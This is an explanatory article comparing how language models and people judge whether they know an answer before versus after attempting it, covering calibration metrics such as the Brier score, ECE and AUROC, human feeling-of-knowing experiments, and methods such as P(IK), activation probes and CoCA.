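# Judging whether one knows an answer before versus after attempting to recall it

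## What is asked before an answer, and what is asked after it?

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its wrong answers to factual questions usually read as smoothly as its right ones, so it helps to estimate the chance that the model is right. A question-only judgment is an estimate made from the question alone, before the model has produced anything, while an answer-conditioned judgment is made once there is an answer to inspect. A question-only judgment takes little computation, and a system could use it to decide whether to search the web or pass the question to a larger model. An answer-conditioned judgment takes more computation but is based on more information. Psychologists made a similar distinction in human memory long before, between the sense that one knows a name and one's confidence in the name that came to mind.

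A model can be shown only a question and asked for the chance that it would get it right, or it can answer first and then be asked for the chance that its answer is correct. For the first kind of estimate, Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, used a prompt that includes the instruction "Do not solve it at all" and asks for a percentage. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give both estimates in a single response. When asked "Della Street was whose secretary?", the model first put its chance of answering correctly at 0.20. It then wrote out some recollections of the television series, correctly answered "Perry Mason", the fictional lawyer, and gave that answer a 0.90 chance of being correct.

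Another method is to ask the model the same question ten times and see whether its answers match, without asking how confident it is. The answers may differ because a model normally uses sampling, which means it draws each next piece of text at random from a list of weighted candidates. The temperature setting controls how far the draw strays from the likeliest candidate. At temperature 0 the model always takes that candidate, and at temperature 1 it draws with the weights as it computed them. Suppose the correct answer is "Perry Mason", and six of the ten answers give it while the other four are scattered. Sample agreement, the share of answers that mean the same thing, is then 0.6, and so is the success rate, the share that are correct. If six had named Sam Spade instead, agreement would still be 0.6, but the success rate could be at most 0.4.

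### Two probabilities and how they relate

Let x be the question, z the reasoning that the model writes on the way to its answer (its chain of thought), y the answer, and c a marker that equals 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Finlay and colleagues define the two judgments as follows, where the bar means "given":

- question-only: P(c = 1 | x)
- answer-conditioned: P(c = 1 | x, z, y)

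Before a model answers a question, the probability covers all the answers it might give, and its correct value is the model's success rate. After the model answers, the probability is that this particular answer is right. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) named the first P(IK), for "I know", and the second P(True), and pointed out that P(True) concerns the world while P(IK) concerns the model. For example, George Washington was the first American president whichever model names him, but whether a model can name him depends on the model. The success rate also depends on the conditions. Kadavath and colleagues estimated it from 30 answers to each question at temperature 1, and the same model could have a different success rate at another temperature.

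Some papers draw a slightly different distinction. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) separates a score U(x), for how unstable a model's answers to a question are, from a score C(x, y), for how much a particular answer should be believed. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with the capital of France, where uncertainty describes the whole distribution over Paris, Toulouse and Lyon, and confidence describes the single answer Paris. U(x) is related to the question-only judgment but not equivalent to it, because a model that answers "Lyon" every time shows no instability yet has a success rate of zero.

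A simple rule ties the two probabilities together. Average the answer-conditioned probability over every answer the model might give, weighting each by how often the model gives it, and the result is the question-only probability. Leaving the reasoning out for brevity:

P(correct | x) = Σ P(y | x) × P(correct | x, y)

Suppose that a model's attempts at a question fall into two equally common groups, one right 90% of the time and the other 30%. The overall success rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. An ideal judge, meaning one that makes the best possible use of whatever it has seen, would give 0.6 before the attempt and either 0.9 or 0.3 after seeing which group it falls into, so its confidence should stay the same on average. The rise from 0.20 to 0.90 on Della Street is consistent with this, since the figure could fall on other attempts, but a change in the average would not be. The larger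 of the two models that Finlay and colleagues trained, with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), had an average confidence of about 0.89 before answering questions from TriviaQA, a standard trivia set, and about 0.68 afterwards. It got 57% of them right, so both averages were too high, the earlier one by much more.

Any given answer to the Della Street question is either right or wrong, so a judge that knew everything would only ever use 0 and 1. A judge uses intermediate values when it can't tell which. A value of 0.9 means that nine in ten of the attempts that look like this one to the judge are right.

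An ideal judge therefore cannot do worse on average by seeing the answer. Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, proved this for forecasts in general. Their theorem covers any strictly proper score, which is a scoring rule that gives a forecaster the best average score only for reporting the true probability. If one forecaster has all of another's information and more, and both use it ideally, the better-informed one scores at least as well on average. The two tie only if the extra information has no further bearing on the outcome. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) reaches the same ordering through mimicry. The better-informed forecaster can always imitate the other, here by ignoring the answer and repeating the question-only forecast.

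### Scoring a judgment

The most common strictly proper score in this field is the Brier score. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (Hebling Vieira, 2026) defines it as the mean of (F − Y)², where F is the forecast probability and Y is the outcome, 1 or 0. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

If a question-only judge always forecasts 0.6 for the earlier question with a success rate of 0.6, the penalty is 0.4² = 0.16 when the model is right and 0.6² = 0.36 when it is wrong. The average penalty is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives the general formula, in which forecasting p for an event that happens with frequency q has an average penalty of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on the forecast, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so no other question-only forecast does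 better than 0.6 here. A forecast of 0.20 would have an average penalty of 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40.

Now let the judge see each attempt. It gives 0.9 after half of them and 0.3 after the rest, and it is calibrated, so that 90% of the first half and 30% of the second half really are right. The first half costs 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09 and the second 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, which averages 0.15. The same figure comes out of a standard decomposition:

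Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between each forecast and the frequency of success among the answers given that forecast, which is zero here. Uncertainty is q(1 − q), where q is the overall success rate, and equals 0.24. Resolution is the average squared distance between the success frequency for each forecast and the overall rate. Both groups lie 0.3 away, so resolution is 0.3² = 0.09. The three terms combine to give 0 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.15. For an ideal judge, resolution is the entire benefit of seeing the answer.

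Two other measures turn up in nearly every study. A judge is calibrated if 70% of the answers to which it gives 0.7 are right, and likewise for every other value. Expected calibration error (ECE) puts a number on the shortfall. It sorts the forecasts into bins, often ten, takes the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, with fuller bins counting for more. AUROC measures discrimination: it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Four judges on the same question, with its success rate of 0.6, come out like this:

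| Judge | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-only, always 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Question-only, always 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Answer-conditioned, 0.9 or 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Same groups, inflated to 1.0 or 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.81 |

The judge in the last row sorts the attempts as well as the one above it, but its probabilities are exaggerated, so its Brier score is worse than that of a judge who never looked at an answer. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) gives the general rule that a forecast is useful only if its resolution exceeds its reliability error. Here the resolution is 0.09 and the reliability error is 0.13.

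The first row shows why a low ECE proves little. A judge that always gives the average accuracy has an ECE of zero but does not distinguish one answer from another. Something close to this happened when Finlay and colleagues tested their method on a set of mathematics problems against a simplified version of CoCA, an earlier method that trains a model to give its confidence before answering. On the 30-billion-parameter model, their method had an ECE of 0.022 and the simplified CoCA 0.023, but the AUROCs were 0.797 and 0.508. The simplified CoCA was right on 82.8% of the problems and had a Brier score of 0.143, almost exactly what a constant forecast of 0.828 would get.

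Brier scores need a baseline too, because always forecasting a model's accuracy, q, scores q(1 − q), which shrinks as questions become very easy or very hard. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the smaller of the two models (7 billion parameters) was right 5% of the time. Finlay and colleagues' method had the best Brier score of the seven they compared on it, 0.163, but always forecasting 0.05 would have given a lower, and so better, score of about 0.05.

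A question-only score cannot separate a right attempt from a wrong attempt at the same question, because both get the same score. Finlay and colleagues built this into their training. The target for the score before answering is the share of the model's 32 attempts at the question that succeed, so it is the same for every attempt. The target for the score after answering is 1 if that attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. A question-only score can still tell easy questions from hard ones, which may be quite useful across a whole test set. On TriviaQA, the smaller model's average score before answering was 0.64 when its answer turned out right and 0.51 when it turned out wrong. After answering, the averages were 0.81 and 0.54, so the gap roughly doubled, although the average for wrong answers also rose slightly. The typical case is much less clear-cut than the Della Street one.

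How much seeing the answer can improve a forecast also varies by question. If the model's success rate on a question is 0.95, a perfect forecast from the question alone already scores below 0.05, and seeing the answer can lower the score by no more than that. The largest possible reduction is 0.25, on a question that the model gets right half the time.

Seeing the answer sometimes makes a real judge less accurate. When Kale gave 400 logic puzzles to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, its Brier score worsened from 0.316 before answering to 0.456 after, and its AUROC from 0.767 to 0.695. By the theorem, the extra information cannot be the cause, so the loss must come from bias or poor use of the evidence. Bias is easy to find. In an experiment reported in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models rated all four options of multiple-choice questions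 with only one right answer, so the ratings should have added up to 100%. Depending on the method, they added up to between 135% and 243% on average when the options appeared as the user's suggestions, and to between 198% and 315% when they appeared as the model's own. Losses like the one on logic puzzles are not typical, though. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that confidence judged after answering was better calibrated and more predictive in nearly every setting, usually by a modest margin.

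The theorem also leaves out the effort of working out an answer. Kale ran the models at temperature 0, where the question in principle determines the answer, so a judge with unlimited computing power could derive the answer and would gain nothing from seeing it. But on mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.6's AUROC rose from 0.500, which is chance, to 0.791 once it could see a worked solution. For a judge with limited computing power, working through the problem is itself a source of evidence.

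### Right, retrievable, stored

"Does the model know this?" can mean at least three things, and discussions often don't distinguish them. The question can be whether the answer the model just gave is right, whether the model will produce the right answer on some attempt, or whether it has the right answer stored, even if it never produces it.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that separates the three. The researchers asked Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same number. The model had a 0.761 probability of writing "BMW" and a 0.012 probability of writing "Volvo", which the researchers also accepted as correct. A set of ten attempts would include "Volvo" about one time in nine, and a thousand attempts did include it, though the full name "Volvo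 Buses" never appeared. Any single answer was therefore very probably wrong, and getting a right one would usually take many attempts.

To test whether a model stores an answer, the researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that estimates from the model's internal activations whether a proposed answer is correct. For one question, the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "Volvo" second, ahead of every wrong candidate. When asked whether each answer was true, the model itself gave 0.980 to both "Volvo Buses" and the wrong answer "BMW Group". The researchers tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions. For 9% of the questions (7.2% under stricter conditions), a thousand attempts never produced the right answer, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong one. In those cases the researchers had to add the right answer to the list by hand. The probe's success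 is closer to recognition than to recall, and it does not by itself provide a way to get the model to produce the answer.

Larger models show a similar gap on a different test. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, had no access to the activations of commercial models, so they counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. By that standard, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encode 95–98% of 2,150 facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall 25–33%. The test for recall was strict. A model had to be right more than half the time on each of four questions about the fact, two of them reversed, so it would fail if it could say where Oasis played their first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Letting the models reason before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that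 they encoded but could not recall directly. So the correct reply to "could you answer this?" may depend on whether the model has time to reason first.

A model can also have a high success rate without recalling anything. One example, which Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans, is a request to name a composite integer between 1 and 100. A model that picked numbers at random would succeed about three times in four. A question-only judgment of 0.75 would then be accurate, but it would not be evidence that the model can tell a composite number from a prime.

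## What have memory experiments found in people?

People who cannot recall a name often feel that they would recognise it if they saw it. Psychologists call this the feeling of knowing. Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, tested the accuracy of this feeling in two experiments, with 22 and 16 people. Participants tried to recall the answers to a list of questions, judged whether they would recognise each answer they had failed to recall, and then took a multiple-choice test. They predicted fairly accurately which answers they would recognise and which they would not. Many later studies agree, although Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, describes the usual accuracy as above chance but "far from perfect".

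A feeling of knowing falls between the two judgments defined earlier. The person has no answer to inspect, as in a question-only judgment, but has already tried and failed to recall one. They predict whether they will recognize the answer among several options, which is easier than recalling it, since guessing among four options succeeds a quarter of the time. The closest parallel in language models is the Volvo B58 question, where the model hardly ever gave the right answer but a probe could pick it from a list.

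Hart explained his result by proposing a memory monitor, a process that detects whether an answer is in memory without retrieving it. Koriat compares this to a computer disk's directory, which shows whether a file exists without the file being opened. A monitor would save effort, since a person could immediately give up on answers that are not there. Nelson and colleagues did find that people had searched longer for answers they felt they knew when the search ended with no answer, but the relationship was absent or negative when it ended in a wrong guess. However, people searched before they rated their feeling of knowing, so a long search may have produced a strong feeling.

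The rival view is that people use clues to infer whether they know an answer, because they cannot detect it directly. Research has focused mainly on two clues, how familiar the question looks and how much comes to mind when people search their memory.

### Familiar questions and fragments of answers

In *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, Reder and Ritter (1992) gave people arithmetic problems, repeating some of them many times. For each problem, people had less than a second to choose whether to recall the answer or calculate it. Some later problems combined the practised numbers with a different operation, so the problem looked familiar but its answer was new. People still tended to choose recall. Reder and Ritter concluded that an early feeling of knowing does not come only from early access to the answer.

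Word pairs, in which the first word is the cue and the second is the target that people try to recall, make it easier to vary familiarity with the cue separately from memory for the target. In *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, Schwartz and Metcalfe had people rate the pleasantness of half the cues beforehand. People later gave those cues higher feeling-of-knowing judgments but recalled their targets no more often. When people generated a target instead of reading it, their recall improved but their judgments did not change. A third experiment, with general-knowledge questions, was less clear-cut because exposure to the answer also raised judgments, and Schwartz and Metcalfe ran a fourth to fix its problems. Metcalfe, Schwartz and Joaquim (1993) similarly found that judgments rose with the number of times people had seen a cue, even when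 the cue had a different target the second time and recall did not improve.

Koriat's account is that people start to search and then judge by how much turns up. In his first experiment, 30 students memorised strings of four consonants, such as FKDR. Each string appeared for one second, and the students then spent 18 seconds naming colours, which left little chance to rehearse it. They reported as many letters as they could remember. To discourage guessing, Koriat gave a point for each right letter but nothing for the whole trial if any letter was wrong. The students then rated, from 0 to 100, their chance of picking out the string from eight options, and took that test. The prompt was "Recall the target" every time, so one question could not look more familiar than another. The averages were:

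| Letters reported | Feeling of knowing (0–100) | Strings recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.9 | 11.6% |
| 1 | 20.8 | 53.2% |
| 2 | 40.1 | 51.2% |
| 3 | 63.7 | 69.7% |
| 4 | 87.6 | 90.0% |

Both columns rise, which the memory-monitor theory also predicts. The two theories differ in what they predict about wrong letters. Koriat compared trials with the same number of right letters and different numbers of wrong ones. Extra wrong letters went with a stronger feeling of knowing in 19 of 20 comparisons, and with worse recognition in 15 of 19. Twice, a student reported four wrong letters, both times giving the string from the previous trial, and the ratings averaged 90. This mistake would be expected if people judge by how much comes to mind, but not if they have a monitor that detects the right string.

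The ratings were still useful, because 88.8% of the letters that students reported were right. Koriat generalises this with an imaginary person who predicts success whenever any answer comes to mind, right or wrong. On a test of 100 questions, this person thinks of 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones and draws a blank on the other 50, so the predictions have an AUROC of 0.92. On a second, equally hard test, the person thinks of 40 right answers and 60 wrong ones, with no blanks. The person therefore predicts success every time, and the AUROC falls to 0.50. The accuracy of the predictions depends on the share of right answers among those that come to mind, which is 80% on the first test and 40% on the second. A language model that never leaves a question blank is in the same position as the person taking the second test, unless it has some other clue.

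Koriat (1995) sorted general-knowledge questions by how often they brought any answer to mind and how often that answer was right. Questions that brought more answers to mind produced a stronger feeling of knowing, whether or not people could recognise the right answer. The feeling predicted recognition when the answers that came to mind were mostly right, but was unrelated or negatively related to recognition when they were mostly wrong. For example, a question about the capital of Australia can produce a misleading feeling of knowing because "Sydney" comes readily to mind. Koriat later extended this reasoning to confidence in a chosen answer, which he linked to how consistently the clues a person samples favour it. This is similar to judging a language model's confidence by how often its sampled answers agree.

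The experiments on familiarity and those on accessibility do not really conflict. Reder and Ritter's time limit left people little time to search their memory, and Koriat's fixed prompt held familiarity constant. A familiar question may also bring more to mind, so raising its familiarity could affect the feeling of knowing in both ways. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001) proposed in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics* that familiarity affects the feeling of knowing early, and that the amount that comes to mind affects it later, but only if the question is familiar enough to set off a search.

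### Judging the same response before and after

Hart's design cannot show whether a judgment improves after a person has produced an answer, because researchers usually ask for a feeling of knowing only when recall has failed. Koriat gives the example of a person asked to name the tiny principality between France and Spain. If the person says "Andorra", the experimenter moves on. If the person says "Liechtenstein", the experimenter asks for a feeling-of-knowing judgment, and the request itself may reveal that the answer was wrong. In a fair comparison, people would judge the same kind of response before and after trying to recall it, whether or not it is right.

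Siedlecka, Paulewicz and Wierzchoń (2016), in *But I Was So Sure!*, compared confidence ratings made before and after people judged solutions to anagrams. Their 97 volunteers had 20 seconds to work on each anagram, then saw a word for about a third of a second and decided whether it was the solution. They rated their confidence on a four-point scale from "I am guessing" to "I am very confident". One group did so after deciding, another after seeing the word but before deciding, and a third before seeing the word. The researchers excluded 11 people, mainly because they got fewer than 60% right and may have been guessing, which left 86.

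Confidence predicted accuracy in all three groups. Each step up the confidence scale multiplied the odds of being right by about 1.9 for people who rated after deciding, 1.5 for those who rated after seeing only the word, and 1.3 for those who rated before seeing it. This last group was also more cautious. When they said they were guessing, they were right about 65% of the time.

People who had seen the word saw the same display whether or not they had decided, so the difference between 1.9 and 1.5 cannot come from the display. This difference is the best evidence that responding itself adds something. It is also the least certain of the results, because its p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect) was 0.046 in a test for a difference in one direction only. A test in both directions would give about 0.09. Some people may have decided silently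 before they gave their rating, in which case the experiment understates what a decision adds.

In *Metacognition about the past and future*, Fleming, Massoni and colleagues (2016) had people judge which of two circles contained more dots. The circles appeared for 0.7 seconds in each of 200 trials. People rated their confidence after every choice. Before every fifth trial, they also predicted their chance of getting it right, without having seen that trial's circles. The researchers had set the difference in dots for each person beforehand, aiming for about 71% accuracy, and kept it fixed. They paid people by a proper scoring rule, so honest ratings earned the most on average.

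For the 39 people in the analysis, predictions made before the choice did not separate right choices from wrong ones significantly better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5). Confidence after the choice separated them significantly better than the predictions did. People were overconfident both times, by amounts that did not differ significantly, and those who were more overconfident before the choice tended to be more overconfident afterwards.

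An AUROC of 0.5 is not a failure of self-knowledge here. All the trials were equally hard and nobody had seen the next one, so an ideal judge would have given the same number every time, namely the person's success rate. People did fall short of this ideal, because they let their predictions drift. Fleming and colleagues fitted a simple learning rule to the drift:

new prediction = old prediction + α × (latest confidence rating − old prediction)

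The average value of α was 0.23, so a person who predicted 0.70 and then gave a confidence rating of 0.90 would raise the prediction to about 0.75. The rule fit better when it used people's own confidence ratings than when it used their actual successes and failures, which they were not told during the main experiment. When difficulty is constant, the long-run average is a better guide than the last few trials.

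Otomo and Kawachi (2026), in *Confidence–performance relationships in prospective and retrospective metacognition across local and global judgments*, asked whether the earlier judgment matches performance any better when it covers several trials. People looked at six striped patches and said whether one had a higher contrast than the rest. They rated their confidence either before the patches appeared or after responding, about either a single trial or a block of five. Each of the 26 people in the analysis completed 600 trials.

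Otomo and Kawachi separated two things that a simple correlation mixes together. One is whether a person does better on the occasions when they are more confident than usual. The other is whether people who are more confident on average are also more accurate. For the first, the odds of being right changed as follows with each standard deviation of confidence (a standard deviation measures the typical spread of the ratings):

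| Rating | One trial | Five trials |
|---|---|---|
| Before | ×1.08 | ×1.04 |
| After | ×1.82 | ×1.28 |

The two figures for ratings made beforehand did not differ significantly from ×1, a value that would mean no relationship. However, people with higher average confidence were more accurate under all four conditions, by factors of 1.2 to 1.4. People may therefore have a reasonable idea of how good they are at a task without being able to predict which attempts will succeed. Unlike Fleming's participants, these people were underconfident throughout, so the direction of bias depends on the task or on how researchers measure bias.

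The later judgment's advantage may come partly or entirely from extra information. In Fleming's and Otomo and Kawachi's experiments, extra information could explain all of it, because people making the earlier judgment had not yet seen the problem. Otomo and Kawachi say their results are compatible with this explanation but do not establish it. In Siedlecka's experiment, the word on the screen could explain part of the advantage, but the rest must come from the act of deciding, which produces new evidence, such as how long the decision took. Fleming and colleagues found that people were more confident after faster choices and after correct ones, although nobody told them which were correct. Evidence from deciding is also extra information, but it comes from the person's own attempt and not from the screen.

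Brain injuries suggest that the two judgments may also involve different processes. Fleming and colleagues cite a study in which damage to one part of the frontal lobes, the right ventromedial prefrontal cortex, made feelings of knowing less accurate but did not affect confidence in past answers. In another study, damage to the sides of the frontal lobes made confidence in past answers less accurate but did not affect feelings of knowing. However, the same pattern could arise if a single process drew on evidence from different parts of the brain. Vaccaro and Fleming (2018), in *Thinking about thinking*, describe direct brain-imaging evidence for a distinction as "surprisingly limited", and a study that compared the two judgments found that they also activated several of the same regions.

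### Predicting later recall

A silent attempt at recall can also improve a judgment. The evidence comes from judgments of learning, in which people who have studied something predict whether they will recall it later. Nelson and Dunlosky (1991) had people study pairs of words and predict whether they would recall the second word when shown the first about ten minutes later. People made some predictions immediately after studying the pair and others after a delay spent studying other pairs. The delayed predictions were much more accurate, a result known as the delayed judgment-of-learning effect.

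The usual explanation is that people test themselves. Immediately after study, the second word is still in mind, so recalling it easily is a poor sign of whether they will remember it in ten minutes. After a delay, a person who sees the first word can try to recall the second from longer-term memory, and whether they succeed is a good predictor of how they will do on the real test. In a follow-up a year later, Dunlosky and Nelson found that the advantage depended on showing the first word alone, which fits this explanation because seeing the whole pair removes the need to recall anything. Spellman and Bjork objected in 1992 that recalling a word in the silent test also makes it easier to recall again, which may account for part of the improvement in accuracy.

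Both explanations mean that a judgment made before any answer appears can still depend on an answer. Koriat thinks this is normal, and that people asked only for a feeling of knowing usually do a quick, partial search first. An experimenter can limit the search with a deadline, as Reder and Ritter did, but cannot easily tell whether someone has already thought of an answer.

In psychology, "judgment of learning" always refers to future recall, but some papers on language models use it for a model's stated confidence after it answers. Vaccaro and Fleming class judgments of learning and feelings of knowing as prospective. They class confidence in an answer already given as retrospective, and this is the human counterpart of the answer-conditioned judgment.

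## How can a model judge from the question alone?

Language models are easier to control in these experiments than people, who may already have thought of an answer when they rate their feeling of knowing. A researcher can stop a model at the end of the question and read a score from it, or require it to write a confidence score first. Even then, the model may have begun computing an answer while reading the question.

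The four main ways to get the score are to ask the model for a probability, train an extra output that predicts success, use a probe to read the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text), and use reinforcement learning to train the model to state its confidence before it answers. Asking needs no training and works with any model that accepts text. The other methods usually need access to the model's parameters or activations.

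### Asking for a probability

*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) asked six open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to estimate their percentage chance of answering each question correctly. On TriviaQA, the estimates had AUROCs between 0.502 and 0.643, so they barely separated the questions that the models got right from those they got wrong. The estimates of the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, were much better on short sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?", with an AUROC of 0.913. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, no model got above 0.598. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model, was just as uneven in Kale's experiments on logic puzzles and mathematics.

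Stated probabilities are usually too high as well. *Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open models. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged 14% accuracy on four sets of maths problems and had an ECE of 0.77, which means its average confidence was about 0.9. Further training on accuracy alone raised its accuracy to 31% and lowered its ECE to 0.62. Its average confidence was still about 0.9, so calibration improved only because more answers were right.

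A yes-or-no question gives a finer score than a written percentage. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* describes a prompt that asks the model whether it can answer the question accurately, with only "Yes" or "No" as a reply. The score is the probability the model assigns to "Yes" as its next word, so the model does not have to write anything. The average AUROC on trivia, science and maths questions was 0.598 for a model with 3.8 billion parameters, 0.555 for one with 8 billion and 0.609 for one with 14 billion.

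On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, the same three models had AUROCs of 0.396, 0.433 and 0.426. A value below 0.5 means a model tended to give a higher probability of "Yes" to questions it later got wrong than to those it got right. Koriat similarly found that people's feeling of knowing can mislead them when a wrong answer comes readily to mind.

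### Training an output that predicts success

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tried to train models to judge from a question alone whether they could answer it. They considered having a model reply to "With what confidence could you answer this question?" with a figure such as 10% or 20%. They hoped that a few examples in the prompt would help the model judge unfamiliar tasks, but they found no major gains in early experiments and chose a different design.

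They attached an extra output, called a value head, to the model. A language model normally outputs a probability for each possible next token, the unit of text (a word or part of a word) that it reads and writes. The value head outputs one more number, P(IK). To train it, the researchers had the model write 30 answers to each trivia question at temperature 1, and marked each answer by comparing it with the known one. If 20 answers were right and 10 were wrong, the training set received 20 copies of the question with the label "I know" and 10 with the label "I don't know". The researchers then adjusted the whole model, including the value head, to reduce a standard penalty called cross-entropy. If p is the model's P(IK), the penalty for this question is:

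−20 log p − 10 log(1 − p)

The training loss is lowest when p is 20/30, the model's success rate, so training moves P(IK) towards the figure that an ideal judge that sees only the question would give.

On trivia questions that were not in its training set, the largest model (52 billion parameters) produced P(IK) scores that had an AUROC of 0.864 and were very well calibrated. For the AUROC, the researchers counted a question as known if more than half of the model's answers to it were right.

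P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt, although the training questions came without supporting text. The model gave a P(IK) of 18% to the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" When the researchers added the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%. Adding articles also raised the average P(IK) across TriviaQA, and shorter articles raised it more, presumably because the answer was easier to find.

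Hints had a similar effect on GSM8K problems. P(IK) generally rose as the researchers included more of a correct worked solution. Solutions that led to a wrong answer also raised it, but by less, and solutions to a different problem lowered it. P(IK) therefore estimates whether the model can answer using the information in its prompt, not only whether it remembers a fact.

### Reading the activations

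A probe leaves the model unchanged and learns only how to read it. The one that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues built is about as simple as a probe can be. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it holds a long list of numbers for each token. The researchers recorded the list at the last token of the question, before the model wrote anything. They then let the model answer at temperature 0 and marked the answer as right or wrong. Averaging the lists for the questions that the model got right gives μ₁, and averaging those for the questions it got wrong gives μ₀. The probe is the difference between the two:

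w = μ₁ − μ₀

For a new question with activations h, the score is the distance of h along this direction, measured from the midpoint m between the two averages:

score = (h − m) · w / |w|

A high score means the activations look like those for questions the model got right. The researchers measured the score's discrimination but not its calibration, because the score is not a probability.

They chose which layer to read by testing on 10,000 TriviaQA questions. Early layers did poorly, and the best one was usually between the middle layer and the last. They then trained the probe on other TriviaQA questions and tested it on trivia and on five other sets. Three of these asked which country a city is in, when a well-known person was born and which country won a particular Olympic gold medal. For comparison, they trained a classifier that saw only a numerical summary of the question's wording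 and none of the model's activations. The average AUROCs over the six models were:

| Test questions | Stated confidence | Text-only classifier | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Birth years | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Cities | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Olympic medals | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Short sums | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| GSM8K | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

On trivia, the text-only classifier beat the probe for five of the six models, so the wording of a question alone is a good predictor of whether a model will get it right. On other subjects, the classifier lost most of its advantage over chance, while the probe held up much better on all of them except GSM8K. The activations must therefore contain useful information that the classifier could not get from the wording, but further controls are needed to tell whether that information reflects knowledge or how hard or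 familiar the question is.

The probe worked reasonably well with 160 training questions, and with 2,560 it did as well as with the full set of 48,540. The variety of the questions mattered more than the number. Probes trained on one of the narrower sets transferred well only some of the time, and the directions they found mostly had little in common, which suggests that some had learned features specific to their own training set.

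Some models wrote "I don't know" even though the prompt pressed them for an answer, and the questions they answered this way had lower scores than the ones they tried and got wrong. Among Mistral 7B's correct birth years, those for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had the highest scores. Wrong answers could also have high scores. For example, the model gave 1892 as the birth year of A. A. Milne, the author of *Winnie-the-Pooh*, ten years too late.

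*Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* introduces Internal Confidence, a method that reads activations without training a probe. It starts from the yes-or-no question described above. A model normally converts the activations at its last layer into probabilities for the next token. Internal Confidence applies the same conversion at every layer for each of the last few tokens of the prompt, which produces a grid of probabilities for "Yes". It then takes a weighted average centred on the last layer and the last token. The weights are proportional to exp(−d²), where d is the distance from the centre in layers or tokens, so a value one step away counts 37% as much as the centre, and a value two steps away counts about 2% as much.

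The average AUROC rose from 0.555 to 0.642 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.609 to 0.671 for the 14-billion-parameter one, but stayed at 0.598 for the smallest. The paper claims consistently better calibration, but its own figures do not support this. For the smallest model, Internal Confidence had an average ECE of 0.127, worse than the 0.075 of the plain yes-or-no score. On trivia, with the largest model, seven of the eight methods that examine an answer discriminated better than Internal Confidence, though they were far slower.

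### Training the model to state its confidence first

A probe or a value head learns from labels based on answers the model gave at one point in time. If the model is still in training, its ability changes and the labels go out of date. Li and colleagues address this with CoCA, which trains the confidence and the answers together. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task several times and training makes the attempts that earn higher rewards more likely.

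For each question, the model writes a group of responses. Each response opens with a confidence score s between 0 and 1 and then gives the answer. A program marks the answers, and the share of right ones in the group, p̂, serves as an estimate of the model's current success rate. Each response then earns two rewards:

- confidence reward: −(s − p̂)²
- answer reward: 1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong

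Suppose six of eight responses are right, so p̂ is 0.75. A response that opened with a confidence of 0.7 gets a confidence reward of −0.0025, and one that opened with 0.2 gets −0.3025. As in Finlay and colleagues' training, the reward doesn't depend on whether the response's own answer was right.

CoCA then subtracts the group's average from each reward, divides by the spread, and uses the result to make that part of the response more or less likely. The confidence reward affects only the confidence tokens, and the answer reward affects only the answer tokens. Otherwise, a lucky right answer could reinforce a badly chosen confidence score that came before it. Because the rewards are relative, a group in which every response states the same confidence provides no signal for changing it, however wrong it is.

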